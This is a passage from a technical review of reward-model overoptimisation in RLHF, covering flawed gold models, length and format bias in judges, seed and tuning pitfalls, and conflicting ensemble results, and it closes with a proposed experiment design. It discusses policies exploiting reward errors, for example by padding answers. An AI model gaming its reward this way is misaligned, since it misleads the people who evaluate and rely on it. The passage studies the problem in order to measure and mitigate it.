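A much less accurate reward model would have done less harm. Suppose another model scores A at 1, B at 2 and C at 0. It ranks only 8% of the reference policy's pairs correctly, because it swaps the two common responses. Training on it at the same β gives a true reward of 1.02, compared with 0.63 for the 92% model. Both are below the reference policy's 1.48, but the 92% model does more harm because optimisation exploits its error, while the 8% model's error is mild.

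### When the gold model is wrong too

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and in Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the gold model both scores the policy and labels the comparisons that train the proxy. Its preferences are the truth by definition, so the gold curve correctly shows whether the policy is getting closer to the target. It remains an open question whether human preferences behave like the gold model's. If the gold model gives padded answers higher scores, the experiment will count a policy that pads its answers as improved.

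Eisenstein and colleagues' evaluator is itself an estimate, trained on the same human labels as the reward models it checks. On Reddit summaries it agrees with those labels 79.5% of the time, well above the 71.4% average of the largest reward models used for training. On the assistant task the figures are 71.5% and 69.2%, so the evaluator is barely more accurate than the models whose errors it should reveal. Human annotators disagree so often on this task that accuracy in the low seventies may be close to the maximum, in which case accuracy cannot show which evaluator is better.

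The shared labels probably explain why the PaLM-2 judge, which was not trained on them, found more overoptimisation than this evaluator did. Even with separate data, the errors may not be independent. Eisenstein and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained one reward model for optimisation and another for measurement on non-overlapping comparisons. Both started from language models with the same pretraining data, which may have hidden some of the overoptimisation.

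Strong gold models also have weaknesses. Ono and colleagues used version 0.2 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold model for their smaller policies. An earlier release of that model averages 73.1% on RewardBench 2 but picks the response that follows a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter, only 42.5% of the time. If the newer version has a similar weakness, a policy could start ignoring such instructions without losing much gold reward.

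### What judges and benchmarks miss

Language-model judges can react to features that have little to do with quality, such as the order of the two responses. Eisenstein and colleagues had PaLM-2 judge the responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts for each and took the majority. This removes most of the effect of order but does not correct a preference for long or well-formatted answers.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the length of answers can affect measured gains. Its method updates the reward model during training, using the policy's internal states. The paper reports that this raised the win rate over ordinary training by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers to general instructions. With a correction for length, the increase was 2.9% to 6.1%, so some of the apparent gain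 came from longer answers. The correction is a statistical estimate, and it does not cover headings, lists or a confident tone.

The choice of judge can affect win rates more than the choice of method. SignCert-PO's win rate on summaries varied by about 35 points between judges, which is more than most of the differences between methods. It still beat Dr.GRPO under every judge.

Researchers can also limit length exploitation by capping response length. Wang and colleagues set the cap at 128 tokens, so no policy could gain much by padding its answers. This makes the gold scores easier to trust, but researchers then learn less about how a robust method would handle length bias, a common kind of reward error.

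Capability benchmarks do not depend on anyone's taste, and a collapse in scores like the one in *R-Align* is hard to dismiss, but they are much less sensitive to changes in how a policy writes. In Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant runs, about half of the answers ended up as lists, far more than in the preference data, and a multiple-choice test would not detect the change. A robust policy can also keep its benchmark scores by changing very little, so stable accuracy is evidence that training did no harm, but not that people prefer the result.

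Tests with injected noise are useful because researchers know exactly what is wrong with the reward. But the usual method, flipping labels at random, does not reproduce the biases that annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Seeds, tuning and model size

Many reported gains are uncertain because they are based on few training runs. With three seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, and with five seeds about 1.2. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, Ono and colleagues' method won 72.0% of comparisons and plain Dr.GRPO won 63.6%, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 6.5 points across three seeds. The 8.4-point lead is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used three PPO seeds in its main comparison and one in the others,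 on the grounds that the results varied little.

A method can appear better than another only because its settings were tuned more. Wang and colleagues chose the settings of their best version from 20 combinations, with five values for the growth of the uncertainty set and four for the softness of the bonus. They describe one held-out set of 512 prompts and seem to have used it both to choose the settings and to report the results. If 20 settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the one that scores highest will look better than it is by about 1.9 standard errors on average. Ono and colleagues selected settings by gold win rate for every method, including the baselines. This makes the comparison fairer, but it still assumes a judge that developers would not have in practice.

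The policies are also small, with half a billion parameters in Wang and colleagues' experiment, 1.4 billion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and at most 6.9 billion in Ono and colleagues' work. The ensemble paper cites Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that more capable policies exploited a flawed reward that less capable ones did not. A reward that looks safe with a small policy may therefore be unsafe with a larger one. Gao and colleagues found that policies of two sizes peaked at about the same KL, which is mildly reassuring, but both policies were small by current standards.

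### Do ensembles help or hurt?

The literature on ensembles shows how much these choices matter. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found in 2023 that an ensemble with a variance penalty did better than a single reward model. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the same rule reached a peak gold reward of 1.00, against 1.20 for plain PPO. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

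| | 2023 ensemble study | 2026 regret study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters |
| Prompts | General instructions (Alpaca) | Dialogue (Anthropic HH) |
| Ensemble members | Five copies of one model, with different seeds | Five different small language models |
| Single reward model | Same size and training as a member | Larger than any member, and already a reward model before fine-tuning |
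| Label noise | None or 25% | None added |
| Variance coefficient c | Chosen after trying several values | Fixed at 1, on standardised scores |
| KL penalty | Chosen separately for each method in the main PPO comparison | None |
| PPO or GRPO updates | 3,000 in most runs | 300 |
| Main score | Final gold reward | Peak gold reward |

Excessive caution does not explain the poor result in 2026. Wang and colleagues also tested the plain average of the five scores, which has no penalty for disagreement, and it peaked at 0.94, slightly lower than with the variance penalty. The 2023 study also found that the penalty beat the average under PPO. The two papers' findings conflict on a separate question, whether an ensemble beats a single reward model.

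That disagreement probably comes from differences in the quality of the ensemble members. Wang and colleagues' members were smaller than their single proxy and, unlike it, were trained only on the gold-labelled pairs. The average of five weak estimates may not be as accurate as one good estimate. In the 2023 study, every member was as good as the single model, so the ensemble started with an advantage.

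Label noise is a weaker explanation, because the 2023 ensembles also won with clean labels, though by less. The missing KL penalty is not enough of an explanation either, because the cautious ensembles still had the highest final gold reward in the 2023 experiments without a penalty. But final reward includes a single model's losses after its peak, which Wang and colleagues' peak scores leave out. This change of measure could by itself have reversed the ranking.

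Ono and colleagues provide a partial check, since they used a KL penalty, tuned every method and reported final win rates. Their ensemble still lost to plain Dr.GRPO in all four summarisation settings, so an ensemble can lose without any of the disadvantages of the 2026 scoring and tuning. The ensemble's three members were smaller than the single reward model, which again fits the explanation based on quality. However, with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, larger members did not improve the ensemble's score on summaries, which does not fit that explanation.

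On general instructions, the kind of task also used in the 2023 study, Ono and colleagues' ensemble beat Dr.GRPO's win rates by 11.4 and 4.6 points. But Dr.GRPO had made the policy worse, and the ensemble's win rates of 38.3% and 46.9% were almost the same as the starting policy's 37.8% and 47.9%. In a table of final scores, this looks like a success for robustness, although skipping training would have given about the same quality.

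Wang and colleagues could test the main explanation by replacing the five small models with five copies of their stronger proxy, trained with different seeds, and reporting both peak and final reward. If the ensemble's peak reward then exceeded PPO's, weak members were the cause of its earlier shortfall.

### A comparison that would show the tradeoff

To measure how much nominal reward a method gives up for robustness and how much protection it gains against reward errors, an experiment has to vary both the strength of robustness and the accuracy of the reward. Each method would run at five strengths, including zero, with three versions of the reward model: one trained on clean labels, one on labels with random flips, and one on labels altered to favour longer responses. The last version matters most because it imitates a bias that annotators share. With three KL coefficients and five seeds,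 this would take 225 runs per method. That is feasible with small models, since Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies per method for each of seven combinations.

The results should appear as full curves of nominal and gold reward, with the gold model trained on unaltered labels. At each strength, the loss in gold reward with the clean reward model is the price of robustness, and the gain with a corrupted one is the benefit. If the developer expects one of these two cases, robustness pays on average when the chance of corruption exceeds:

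price / (price + benefit)

For the results in the DPO section, the threshold is 51% for DPO-PRO in the public health task and 55% for WDPO with Qwen under the combined shift. Papers that report only the benefit omit the number developers need for this decision.

Every method should get the same number of tuning runs. This includes plain training, because its KL coefficient and stopping point also need tuning. Researchers should choose all settings with one judge and one set of prompts, then report results with another judge on new prompts. They should fix the stopping rule in advance, for example at a KL chosen from a separate run, and report the peak score only as an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve.

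People should then compare a sample of responses without knowing which method produced them. The sample has to include responses from late in training, where a gold model is most likely to fail. If the gold model agrees with people on 75% of pairs from the starting policy but only 55% of pairs from the final one, its judgments late in training are close to chance, and any ranking of methods based on that part of the gold curve should be discarded.
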